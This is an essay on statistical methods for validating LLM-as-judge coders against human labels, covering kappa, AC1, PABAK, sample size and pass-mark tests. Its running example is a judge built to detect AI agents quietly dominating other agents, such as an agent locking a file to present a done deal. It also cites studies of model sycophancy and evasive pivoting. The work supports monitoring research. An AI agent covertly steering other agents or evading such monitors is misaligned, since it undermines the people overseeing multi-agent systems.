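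In the version of Krippendorff's alpha for ranked labels, the distance between two ranks depends on how often the coders used those ranks and any in between. On a scale where nearly every message scores 0, a disagreement between 0 and 1 counts for much more than one between 3 and 4. This weighting suits a researcher who mainly wants to know whether coders can tell dominating messages from the rest. In Krippendorff's worked example with four coders, alpha is 0.74 if the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

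Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted coefficients suit many coding tasks better than kappa, but they concede that their values are even harder to interpret. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, Cicchetti and Fleiss found by simulation that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the size of the scale.

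### The same 16 disagreements

Now suppose dominating messages are common. The human and the judge each flag 100 of 200 messages and again disagree on 16. Raw agreement is still 92%, but chance agreement drops from 0.82 to 0.5, so kappa rises from 0.56 to (0.92 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.84.

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called the pattern in their title a paradox. Many researchers now call it the prevalence problem, where prevalence is the share of messages that truly belong to a category. The 1990 paper also describes a second paradox, in which coders who flag messages at different rates can get a higher kappa than coders who flag them at similar rates. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, illustrates it with two pairs of raters who each agree on 60 items out of 100. In the first pair, one rater marks 60 items as positive and the other marks 70, and their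 kappa is 0.13. In the second pair, the raters mark 60 and 30, and their kappa is 0.26.

The first paradox is less paradoxical than it looks, because the judges in the two 200-message tables are not equally good. The judge with the kappa of 0.84 finds 92% of the dominating messages, and the other finds 60%. In both tables the human and the judge flag equally often, and kappa then equals recall minus the false positive rate, which is 0.92 − 0.08 for the first judge and 0.60 − 0.04 for the second. Missing 8 dominating messages out of 20 is worse than missing 8 out of 100, so the lower kappa seems right.

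Kappa can change with prevalence even when a judge's recall and false positive rate stay the same. If the judge with 60% recall scores a corpus of 10,000 messages, of which 100 are dominating, it finds 60 of them and wrongly flags about 440 others. Raw agreement rises to 95%, but kappa falls to 0.19. The low kappa is a fair warning for an operator who has to follow up each flag, since only 60 of the 500 flags are correct, compared with 12 of 20 in the original table. But it is misleading for a researcher who wants to know whether the judge is worse at telling dominating messages from others in one corpus than in another.

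Researchers can also be too quick to blame a low kappa on prevalence. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) used a GPT-based annotator to label emotions in posts about how QAnon affects people's relationships. For sadness, the annotator agreed with one human rater on 90% of 100 posts, but kappa was 0.26. The paper attributes the low kappa to the 96% of the sample that expressed sadness, and prefers measures that don't correct for chance. That imbalance does lower kappa, but an annotator that answered "sad" for every post would have matched the rater at least as often, so the 90% agreement is no evidence that the model can recognise a post that isn't sad.

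### PABAK and AC1

Statisticians have proposed coefficients that stay high when a category is rare. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at one half for two labels, regardless of how often the coders use each label. It therefore equals 2 × observed agreement − 1, or 0.84 for both 200-message tables. With k labels, chance agreement is 1/k, as *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) explains in its check of a judge for legal simulations. PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement.

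Gwet's AC1 assumes that coders know the answer for some items and guess at random between the two labels on the rest, so only the guesses can produce agreement by chance. Nobody can observe which items were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels split, as 4p(1 − p), where p is again the pooled share of "dominating" labels. Half of the guesses should agree, which makes chance agreement 2p(1 − p). In the first table that is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or 0.90. In the balanced table AC1 is 0.84. AC1 is therefore higher for the judge that misses 40% of the dominating messages than for the one that misses 8%.

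Gwet argues for AC1 using the example of two raters who each recognise 90% of positive items and 90% of negative ones. They agree on 82% of items however common positives are. Their kappa is 0.64 when half the items are positive, 0.39 when 10% are and 0.07 when 1% are, while their AC1 is 0.64, 0.74 and 0.78 at the same prevalences. He thinks it absurd that skilled raters should look unreliable just because what they are looking for is rare. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than versions of kappa did. AC1 became popular after *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) tried both measures on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, covers AC1 and AC2, a weighted version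 for ranked labels.

These are decent arguments if the question is whether a codebook is repeatable and all categories matter equally. They are much weaker if the rare category is the one of interest, as it usually is with dominance. Consider three judges tested on 200 messages of which the human flags 20:

| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 20, of which 12 match the human's | 92% | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 60% |
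| Never flags anything | 90% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Flags 20, all of them wrong | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0% |

The bottom row swaps the two labels in an example from *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023). It shows the lowest agreement possible between two coders who each flag 10% of messages, yet AC1 is still 0.76. Vach and Gerke trace this to AC1's formula, which uses 2p(1 − p) as the probability of chance agreement. If two coders label independently and both flag at rate p, that is actually the probability that they *disagree*. As a category gets rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 subtracts less for it. They conclude that AC1 is a different measure from kappa, not a corrected version of it, so a pass mark meant for kappa doesn't apply to AC1.

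In the middle row, a judge that never flags anything scores within 0.01 of one that finds most of the dominating messages. *Reading Between The Lines* treats a PABAK of 0.70 or more as strong agreement between judge and humans. A judge that never flags anything would reach that level on any category with a prevalence of 15% or less.

Gwet himself describes agreement statistics as broad summaries and suggests calculating agreement separately for a category of special interest. For the original 200 messages, one such calculation gives 2 × 12 ÷ (20 + 20), or 60%, for "dominating" and 2 × 172 ÷ (180 + 180), or 96%, for the rest. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) similarly reports AC1 for models that decide which papers belong in a literature review, but separately counts the relevant papers that each model wrongly excluded, because losing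 them harms a review more than including a few irrelevant ones. For a dominance judge, recall and the false positive rate seem more important than the choice between kappa and AC1. If researchers also report the four counts, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

### How many messages are enough?

All the figures for the 200 messages are estimates, and another 200 from the same corpus would give different ones. A simple formula for the standard error of kappa, found in the statistical notes *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations*, is

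standard error = √[observed × (1 − observed) ÷ (n × (1 − chance)²)]

where "observed" and "chance" are the two agreement rates and n is the number of messages. For the first table this is about 0.107, so a 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.76. The judge might be mediocre or fairly good.

Recall is just as uncertain, because it depends on only the 20 truly dominating messages among the 200. Its interval is about 60% plus or minus 21 points. To estimate recall r to within a margin m, a researcher needs about 1.96² × r(1 − r) ÷ m² truly dominating messages. With a recall of 60% and a margin of 10 points, that is 92. Finding that many takes about 920 random messages at 10% prevalence and about 9,200 at 1%.

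Even these numbers are optimistic for transcripts. The formulas assume independent messages, but messages from the same chat share agents, a task and often an ongoing disagreement. If the judge misreads one agent's polite style, it may repeat that mistake twenty times in a row. So 920 messages from 20 chats provide less information than 920 messages from 920 chats.

Oversampling messages that are likely to be dominating needs fewer human labels, but the results must be corrected for the oversampling. Suppose a judge has flagged 1,000 of 10,000 messages, and a human labels 250 of the flagged messages and 450 of the others. The human finds 150 dominating messages in the flagged group and 20 in the unflagged group. Without the correction, the judge appears to have caught 150 out of 170, a recall of 88%. But the human labeled one in 4 of the flagged messages and only one in 20 of the unflagged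 ones, so each dominating message found stands for 4 in the flagged group and 20 in the unflagged group. The corrected estimate is 600 caught and 400 missed, a recall of 60%.

The reweighted estimate is right on average, but sampling by the judge's flags saves very little work. The margin of error is about 11 points, barely smaller than it would be with 700 randomly chosen messages, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 messages the judge missed, each of which counts as 20 messages in the estimate.

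Looking for likely positives works better with something other than the judge, such as a second model that flags anything that could conceivably be a control attempt. Say this screen puts 2,000 messages in a likely pile and 8,000 in an unlikely one, and the human labels 200 from each. The human finds 96 dominating messages in the likely pile, 60 of which the judge had flagged, and one in the unlikely pile, which the judge had missed. Each labelled message represents 10 messages in the likely pile or 40 in the unlikely one, so the judge caught an estimated 600 of 1,000 dominating messages (960 + 40), which is again 60%. The margin of error is about 10 points, as it would be with 920 random messages, but the human has labelled only 400.

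The unlikely pile is worth sampling even though 200 labels turned up only one dominating message. That message stands for 40 in the full pile, and two more like it in the sample would have lowered the estimated recall to 56%. The dominating messages in that pile are also likely to be quiet ones, like Reviewer's remark that it has merged the branch and locked the file, which a screen and a judge could easily both miss. Kappa should be calculated with the same weights, because oversampling raises the prevalence of dominating messages in the sample and kappa changes with prevalence.

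### Nineteen transcripts

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) has most of these problems. In the study, 452 people had voice conversations with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In some conversations, the researchers instructed it to defend one side. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each whole transcript, coding it for six rhetorical techniques, for sycophancy, and for whether GPT-4o engaged with the person's reasons. One of the researchers coded 57 transcripts by hand, using 38 to refine the judge's prompt and 19 to test it.

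On the 19 test transcripts, the judge and the researcher agreed 92% of the time on average. Both found reframing, a technique that changes the meaning or conceptual frame of the user's point, in all 19 transcripts. Chance agreement is then 1, so kappa is 0 ÷ 0 and undefined. PABAK is a perfect 1.00, but because no transcript lacked reframing, the test couldn't show whether the judge would notice its absence. For two other techniques, kappa was exactly 0 despite agreement of 89% and 95%.

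Frantzi and colleagues therefore also reported PABAK, and relied on it and raw agreement to accept most of the codes. They also reported the number of errors in each direction, which is more informative. The technique closest to a control attempt is pivoting, where the model evades an argument by changing the subject. The researcher found pivoting in three transcripts, and the judge found it in one of those three. PABAK was 0.79, but recall was 33%. With three cases, an exact 95% interval for recall runs from about 1% to 91%.

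Pivoting matters to the study's conclusions. In the full set, the judge reported it in 55% of conversations where the model had to argue that feminism has gone too far, and in 21% to 27% of the others. The test can't show how accurate these figures are. If the judge caught only a third of cases and raised no false alarms, as the 19 transcripts suggest, the 55% would imply that pivoting occurred in 165% of conversations. That is impossible, so the estimate from those transcripts must be wrong for at least part of the corpus.

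The result for sycophancy was just as fragile. The judge and the researcher had a kappa of 0.64, which the paper describes as substantial. When a second member of the team coded the same 19 transcripts, the judge's kappa with that coder was 0.00. The researcher had called 18 of the conversations sycophantic, the second coder called all 19 sycophantic, and the judge called 17 sycophantic. The two coders disagreed on only one transcript, which accounts for the entire drop in kappa. PABAK fell only from 0.89 to 0.79.

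More transcripts without sycophancy would have made a better test. The judge labeled about 40 of the 452 conversations as not sycophantic, so the researchers could have coded those by hand, along with a random sample of the rest, and weighted the results.

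## What has comparing automated coding with human coding shown?

The judge that looked for sycophancy in 19 transcripts did well or badly depending on which of two people supplied the reference labels. Content analysts have a standard procedure for testing automated coders that makes such accidents less likely:

1. Write the codebook.
2. Train the coders on practice texts, and revise the codebook where they misunderstand it.
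3. Have at least two coders label the same fresh texts independently, and measure their agreement.
4. Settle on one reference label per text, by majority vote, by discussion or by choosing one coder.
5. Tune the automated coder on one part of the labelled texts, for instance by rewording its prompt.
6. Test it once on the other part.

*SPOT* (2025), a collection of French online comments labelled for critical interventions in a conversation, is a fairly careful example of human coding. Three annotators independently coded ten difficult comments, discussed their differences and changed the rules. Once the rules were final, two more trained experts independently coded 500 comments, with an alpha of about 0.80. For step 4, however, the project used the first annotator's labels as the gold standard. A model is therefore marked wrong if it gives the same label as the experts on a comment where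 they disagreed with that annotator.

Researchers skimp most often on the last step. Suppose someone tries ten versions of a judge's prompt on a sample with 20 dominating messages, and each version would find 60% of such messages in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring version will find about 15 of the 20 by luck, and the researcher will report a recall of about 75%. On a second sample, recall would fall back to around 60%, unless the researcher tuned the prompt on that sample too.

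### From dictionaries to language models

Researchers compared automated coding with human coding before they had large language models. In the early 2010s, automated coding meant counting words from a dictionary, letting software group texts by topic, or training a classifier on hand-coded examples. None of these methods worked much like a person reading. In *Text as Data*, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) told political scientists that such methods were no substitute for close reading and needed extensive validation for each new problem. Researchers generally blamed low agreement with human coders on the algorithm, which was reasonable at the time.

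The same advice carried over to language models. *How to use Large Language Models for Text Analysis* (Törnberg, 2023) showed beginners how to have GPT-4 score political speeches for populism and compare the scores with those in an existing human-coded database. Alpha between GPT-4 and the database was 0.635. The human coders had reached 0.827 with each other, but they had talked through their disagreements and worked from different instructions than GPT-4.

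Törnberg then read the speeches on which GPT-4 and the humans differed most. In one, the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi spoke about the soldiers who fought the Nazis. The humans had called it populist and GPT-4 had not, and Törnberg thought GPT-4's answer was reasonable. He advised readers to use such cases to improve both the prompt and the concept, and not to treat human coding as an unquestioned standard. This is good advice for step 5, but alpha calculated afterwards on the same speeches is no longer a test.

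### When the reference labels are wrong

Human mistakes in the reference labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are truly dominating, and a judge labels all 1,000 correctly. The human coder, whose labels serve as the reference, finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. The reference then contains 125 dominating messages, of which the judge flagged 80, so the judge's measured recall is 64% and its kappa is 0.68.

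If a judge is exactly as error-prone as the human but their errors are independent, it matches about 66 of the 125 reference labels, a measured recall of 53%. If it makes its errors on the same messages as the human, its measured recall is 100%, well above the perfect judge's. Shared errors are therefore more dangerous than independent ones. A human and a judge are likely to share quite a few if both see only the chat and not the log of who locked which file.

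Song, Tolochko and colleagues (*In Validations We Trust?*, 2020) ran large-scale simulations in which the true labels were known. They found a substantially greater risk of drawing the wrong conclusion about an automated coder when researchers had not ensured the quality of the human labels. They also observed that in practice researchers often don't check this quality.

Double-coding can reveal that human codes are unreliable, since two coders with the error rates above, erring independently, would reach a kappa of only 0.46. A majority vote among three such coders would remove most of the error in the perfect judge's measured recall, raising it from 64% to 93%. Neither method helps if all the coders make the same mistake, because they then agree on the wrong code.

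### Fourteen tasks, thirteen models

Nakamura and colleagues designed a comparison that did not assume the humans were right. They took 14 published political science studies, chose one yes-or-no question from each, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, and drew 100 texts at random from each study's corpus. The three researchers, all PhD students, coded every text, as did 13 language models ranging from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.5 from April 2026. Humans and models used the same codebooks, and the humans did not discuss difficult cases.

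If a model codes as well as a person, it should agree with people about as often as they agree with each other. If disagreement comes from the texts and not from the coder, the same texts should be hard for people and models alike. To check this, the researchers set aside one human coder at a time, sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed, and compared each model's codes with those of the person set aside.

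| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between humans | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between model and human, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Model matches the third human when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Model matches the third human when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

Both predictions held, except that Mistral 7B agreed with the humans less than the other models did. On the harder tasks, the other 12 models agreed with the humans slightly more than the humans agreed with each other. The models may have applied the codebook more consistently than any one person did. In the earlier example, the perfect judge likewise had a kappa of 0.68 with a human, while two such humans had only 0.46 with each other. But models whose coding fell between the three people's personal habits could also produce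 this result.

The models also disagreed with each other more on texts where the human coders disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues measured the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes, so 0 means unanimity and 0.5 means an even split. On the easier tasks, this measure averaged 0.075 where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 where they were not. The researchers suggest using disagreement between models to find difficult texts and send them to people.

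That seems useful, but it will miss some texts that divide people. A disagreement value of 0.25 is about what results when 11 models choose one label and 2 choose the other, whereas a two-to-one split among three humans gives 0.44. Many texts that divided the people must therefore have produced fairly little disagreement among the models. Agreement among a panel of LLM judges about a message thus doesn't show that people would agree about it.

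### How good were the humans?

The human benchmark was low because the three coders had no training, no pilot round and no chance to reconcile their readings (steps 2 and 4 of the standard procedure). The researchers left these steps out on purpose, because discussion would have given the humans information that the models lacked, but they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have done better. They found that recent models are about as consistent as attentive people who have just been given a codebook.

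Several checks suggest that the three researchers were not unusually poor coders. In the three studies where they could compare their labels with the original ones, they disagreed with the original coders no more than with each other. They also repeated the exercise with detailed codebooks from three other projects. In one of these, on political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, compared with 0.46 for the researchers. The models may have been better at a task with 12 categories, though it is hard to rule out that they had seen some of this published data in training.

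Specialists struggled with the same texts as everyone else. For two of the tasks, Nakamura and colleagues gave political scientists who work on the subject the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% on the second, so expertise evidently didn't resolve whatever made the second ten difficult.

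The 165 crowd workers, paid participants recruited online, did worse, agreeing with each other only 60% of the time on the easy texts from those two tasks. The models matched the specialists on 90% of these texts but the crowd workers on only 68%. A researcher who used individual crowd workers' answers as reference labels would have judged the models mediocre on texts they coded much as the specialists did. This is the same distortion as in the worked example above, but observed with real coders.

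### A clearer codebook

If vague rules cause much of the disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one of their worst tasks, deciding whether advice given to American leaders in Cold War crises was mainly about the adversary's politics or about military matters. They wrote a longer codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha between the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the newer models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the humans, but Mistral 7B and another small model got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

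The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because everyone recoded the same 100 texts. The humans had seen them before, and rules written with these texts in mind may fit them better than they fit the rest of the corpus. But the models carried nothing over from the earlier round, so familiarity can't explain their improvement. The researchers also tested all 64 combinations of including or omitting parts of the prompt. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with the humans by about 3 percentage points, more than any other part. Assigning the model a role added about 1 point.

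For a dominance judge, this suggests using the first round of human labels to improve the codebook. If two people can't agree on whether a polite suggestion counts as a control attempt, rewording the prompt until the judge agrees with one of them achieves very little.

### Four rare categories

Dominating messages may well be rare in many transcripts, so the most relevant of the 14 tasks are those with few positive cases. In four tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The coders looked for climate change as a security threat in UN speeches, Western dysfunction in descriptions of state media videos, public funds in the minutes of Indian village assemblies, and commercial issues in interviews with retired diplomats. Raw agreement between the human coders was 85% to 90%, but alpha was 0.37 to 0.43.

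Nakamura and colleagues attribute the low alphas partly to this imbalance, and note that with 100 texts a single changed label can change alpha a lot. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the question about attacks on an opponent had even fewer positives and the highest alpha, 0.87. Raw agreement on that question was 98.7%. When three coders split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so 98.7% means that they split on only two of the 100 texts. Together with the alpha of 0.87, this implies that only about 5% of their labels were positive.

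The same arithmetic gives a much worse result for the diplomats' interviews. About 9% of the labels were positive, the coders split on 15 texts, and all three could have seen a commercial issue in at most three or four. So when any coder saw a commercial issue, at least one other usually didn't. The 90% raw agreement came almost entirely from interviews in which no coder saw one.

The reference labels for a dominance judge could easily be like these. The judge's measured recall would then depend mostly on how someone had resolved the 15 disputed texts and very little on the few clear ones.

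### Near-perfect scores on easy posts

Language models have scored far higher in other comparisons. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a public test of cheap models on social-science coding. In the first version, models must label 1,000 short posts about academic papers as sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, a neutral question or a statement about procedure. Of 59 models, the best ones agreed with the reference labels 97% to more than 99% of the time. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, would code 50,000 posts for about five dollars.

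These reference labels came from language models, not human coders. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post stayed in the benchmark only if both of them and Claude Opus 4.1 gave it the same label. Haman then looked through all 1,000 posts for obvious errors. He states that the scores show agreement with this procedure on clearly classifiable posts, not that models match trained human coders. Seven of the ten highest-scoring models came from Google or OpenAI, whose models wrote the posts, and this shared origin may have raised their scores slightly.

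The posts were also easier than most real text. The prompt specified posts that a human reader would find easy to interpret, and in the balanced half of the benchmark all three models agreed on 500 of 518 candidates. ContentBench therefore leaves out most of the ambiguity that seems to explain the lower figures in the political science tasks. The two results are compatible because good models make few mistakes on clear texts, while many real messages are unclear.

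ContentBench is more useful for showing that a model can do well overall but poorly on one kind of post. On the balanced half, the 59 models correctly identified an average of 52% of the sarcastic posts, compared with 93% to 96% of the posts in each of the other four categories. One sarcastic post praised the robustness of a finding that disappeared without participant 12. Only 12 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm, and the rest classified the post as genuine praise. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, agreed with 76% of the labels in the balanced half but only 4% in a separate set of difficult sarcastic posts.

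Messages that quietly control a conversation between AI agents are like sarcasm in that their wording suggests one thing while they do another. The best cheap models classified even difficult sarcastic posts almost perfectly, so this kind of mismatch is not inherently beyond LLMs. But an LLM judge could still miss controlling messages that look like status reports and do very well on an easy test set, which contains mostly orders and refusals.

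### Judges that took sides between humans

Two groups of people who rate the same material sometimes get opposite results, and comparing a judge with "the humans" then makes little sense. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) describes three such cases from a project that repeats published evaluations of text-writing systems. In each case, two teams repeated the original evaluation, and only one team's results closely matched it.

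Huidrom and Belz gave the same rating tasks to 12 small groups of language models. All 12 groups' ratings agreed with the original evaluation and with the team that had confirmed it. On meeting summaries, for example, the models' average scores for each system correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the original scores, and at roughly zero with those of the team whose results had differed. Huidrom and Belz suspect that this team made a data-handling mistake, which could have separated the scores from the summaries they belonged to. In another case the correlations were negative, and Huidrom and Belz suggest that someone may have accidentally reversed the sign of the scores.

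The correlations are less impressive than they look, because each covers only a handful of systems. One case compared three systems, and the lowest correlation between any group of models and the original was 0.84. If the scores were unrelated, a correlation at least that high would still occur almost one time in five. The meeting summaries came from six systems and from human writers, whose summaries received by far the highest scores in the original. Without the human-written summaries, the published scores give correlations between the models and the original of only about 0.2 to 0.6.

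Even so, the dissenting team had ranked the human-written summaries third of seven, which is odd enough to check again. The models were useful here because they gave a reason to recheck the human data. They would be less useful for deciding which of two codings of dominance is right, since several models can make the same mistake, and one of the human teams may make it too.

### Whose reading of message 5?

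These results have led to a dispute about what human labels are for. On the traditional view, they are the standard for judging automated coding, and bad labels should be replaced with better ones. Song and colleagues call for high-quality human labels in any study of political communication that uses automated coding. Without a standard, researchers can excuse any mistake by their judge as a different interpretation.

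The other view is that a human label is one defensible reading among several. Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer attentive human coders to capable models on quality alone. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, argue that researchers too readily treat agreement as truth and disagreement as error. Annotators may agree only because they have similar backgrounds, or disagree because the text supports more than one reading. In experiments in the Netherlands and the United States, van der Velden and colleagues asked people what position a political statement took. People who knew more about politics were more likely to find a position in sentences that did not explicitly state one.

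Suppose two human coders label Reviewer's message "I've already merged the cache branch and locked the file" a control attempt, while a third coder and the LLM judge label it a status report. If human labels are the standard, the majority label is correct and the judge has missed a dominating message. If human labels are only interpretations, the judge has made no mistake. Both conclusions seem premature because they ignore why the labels differ.

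The coders may have disagreed because of the codebook. If it doesn't mention accomplished facts, the coders had to invent their own rules, and those rules differed. A new rule could count any announced action that prevents another agent from making a decision as a control attempt. Message 5 would then be a control attempt, and a judge that still called it a status report would be wrong. The traditional view works well here, but only after the codebook is revised.

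The coders may also have lacked information. Suppose the codebook counts a lock only if an agent uses it to get its way. If the log shows that the software locks every file after a merge, the third coder and the judge were right, no matter how many people disagreed with them. Like the politically informed people in the experiments by van der Velden and colleagues, a coder who knows how the team works will see things in the message that others can't. Adding more coders who see only the chat would not help, and they might all agree on the wrong answer.

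The second view is most convincing when the rule is clear, the log is available and careful people still disagree. For example, Reviewer might have locked the file by hand, as team members usually do after a merge, but a minute after Planner had insisted on the login bug. Forcing this case into one category would make the labels look more certain than they are. It seems better to keep both readings and report later estimates of how often agents dominate as a range.

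This tolerance needs a limit, or it will become an excuse for the judge's errors, as the traditional side fears. A reasonable condition is that human coders with the same rules and information as the judge must have disagreed about the message before anyone looked at the judge's label. Human coders are likely to agree that "Coder, drop the cache work and fix the login bug first" is an attempt to direct Coder, so missing it should count as an error by the judge.

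Even with this condition, the excuse could cover most of a rare category. In the diplomats' interviews, coders disagreed about 15 of the texts that at least one of them called commercial, and agreed on at most four. If dominance is similar, dropping every disputed message would leave a test made up mostly of plain orders, which almost any judge would pass. Researchers can avoid this by reporting recall separately for messages that every coder flagged and messages that only some did. This would show whether a judge misses plain orders or only cases that people also dispute, such as the locked files.

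## What pass mark should a judge have to meet?

Reporting recall separately for clear and disputed messages shows what a judge misses, but it doesn't settle whether the judge is good enough to use. Some researchers require a fixed level of agreement. Others ask whether the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, whether it could replace any one of the human coders, or whether its agreement falls within a range chosen before the results were known. The judge in the 200-message table, with a kappa of 0.56, passes under some of these rules and fails under others.

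### Fixed cut-offs

Krippendorff advises researchers to rely only on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw no more than tentative conclusions from labels between 0.667 and 0.80. In his 1980 textbook on content analysis, he explains that he and his colleagues adopted these thresholds as a working rule for a 1969 study of television violence, and he suggests them as a guideline for others. He also gives a practical reason for a threshold near these values. When the coding of two variables has a reliability below about 0.7, coding errors often hide a real association between them. But he thought the right threshold depended on what the labels were for.

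The other familiar scale comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. A kappa of 0.56 is moderate on this scale, but that label alone isn't enough to decide whether to use the judge.

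The judge fails both of Krippendorff's cut-offs. If 14 of its 20 flags had matched the human's instead of 12, kappa would be 0.667, and with 17 it would be 0.83. So a judge that clears 0.80 can still miss 3 of 20 dominating messages and wrongly flag 3 others. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of the mistakes. A fixed cut-off doesn't reflect those consequences, but it does prevent researchers from changing the pass mark after seeing the results.

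*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) applied Krippendorff's cut-offs to 46 model configurations tested in April 2026. Each configuration picked the main unmet need in each of 150 fictional interviews with refugees, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written to the researchers' specifications. Two experienced coders reached an alpha of 0.94 with each other, and a lead researcher settled their few disagreements. Thirty-two configurations reached 0.80. The paper classes six more as tentative and eight as unreliable, but one of those six had an alpha of 0.651 and should be classed as unreliable.

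Some of the 32 passes are uncertain. With 150 interviews, the lowest passing alpha, 0.807, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.88. If the whole interval had to lie above 0.80, a model would need an alpha of about 0.86. Marston and colleagues examined 14 of the passing models more closely, and at least five of them fall below 0.86.

A judge can also have a good overall alpha and still do badly on one category. In 19 interviews the main need was protection from discrimination, and six of the 14 models identified it in fewer than 80% of those interviews. They tended to choose the service the person had been refused, such as medical treatment, as the main need. One of the six, GPT-oss-120b, had an overall alpha of 0.88. A dominance judge could likewise reach 0.80 by coding orders and refusals correctly while missing most of the quiet takeovers.

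### As good as another person

Fixed cut-offs can be unfair because noisy human labels lower even a perfect judge's score. Suppose two coders reach a kappa of 0.54, as the experts in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* did. If they are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, a perfect judge would reach a kappa of only about 0.73 (the square root of 0.54) with either of them and would fail a cut-off of 0.80.

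Many researchers therefore ask for parity, meaning that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The judge with a kappa of 0.56 meets that standard, since the coders' kappa with each other is 0.54.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 models for parity at grading answers to questions. Three trained annotators graded the same 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, with an average kappa of 0.80 between them. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average grade, and 36 models managed this. Han and colleagues then calculated each model's average kappa with the annotators and measured how far it lay from the average kappa between annotators:

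z = (model's kappa with humans − humans' kappa with each other) ÷ standard deviation of the humans' kappas

A model counted as "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z was above 1. The 23 human-like models and 4 super-consistent ones all passed.

Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation was calculated from three numbers. Judging by the published scores, it was about 0.025, small enough that tiny differences could change a model's class. One model was classed as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 was classed as human-like with 0.806, because Han and colleagues recalculated the human figures for each model. Oddly, more models would have passed if the three pairs of annotators had agreed less evenly, because the standard deviation would have been larger.

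Han and colleagues offer two explanations for super-consistency. The models may find the right answer more reliably than any one person does, or they may follow the majority view and miss subtleties that people legitimately disagree about. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. The perfect judge described above would also be super-consistent, with a kappa of 0.73 compared with the coders' 0.54, so it would be a mistake to fail a judge just for exceeding human agreement. For dominance, researchers can sometimes determine which explanation is right by taking the messages where the judge sided with one coder against another and checking the action log to see what the agents did.

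### Leaving out one coder at a time

An average can also hide a judge that agrees well with two coders and badly with a third. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with each coder separately. The test needs at least three people who label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. For dominance labels from Ana, Ben and Carl, it works like this:

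1. Leave out Ana. For each message, calculate what share of the remaining coders gave the same label as Ana, and what share gave the same label as the judge.
2. Count how often Ana's share was at least as high as the judge's, and how often the judge's was at least as high as Ana's. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract a margin from Ana's rate, and test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the result. If it is, the judge wins against Ana.
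4. Repeat this for Ben and Carl, correcting for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of coders against whom the judge wins. The judge passes at 0.5 or more, so with three coders it has to win against two.

The margin reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a human coder. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge therefore "wins" against a coder unless it is worse by more than the margin.

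Suppose Ana and Ben label "I've already merged the cache branch and locked the file" a control attempt, while Carl and the judge label it a status report. Whichever coder is left out, the judge ties with that coder, so the message doesn't count against the judge. If all three coders flag a plain order and the judge doesn't, the judge does worse than each of them. The test therefore penalizes a judge for missing something every coder saw, but not for taking a minority view that a human coder shares.

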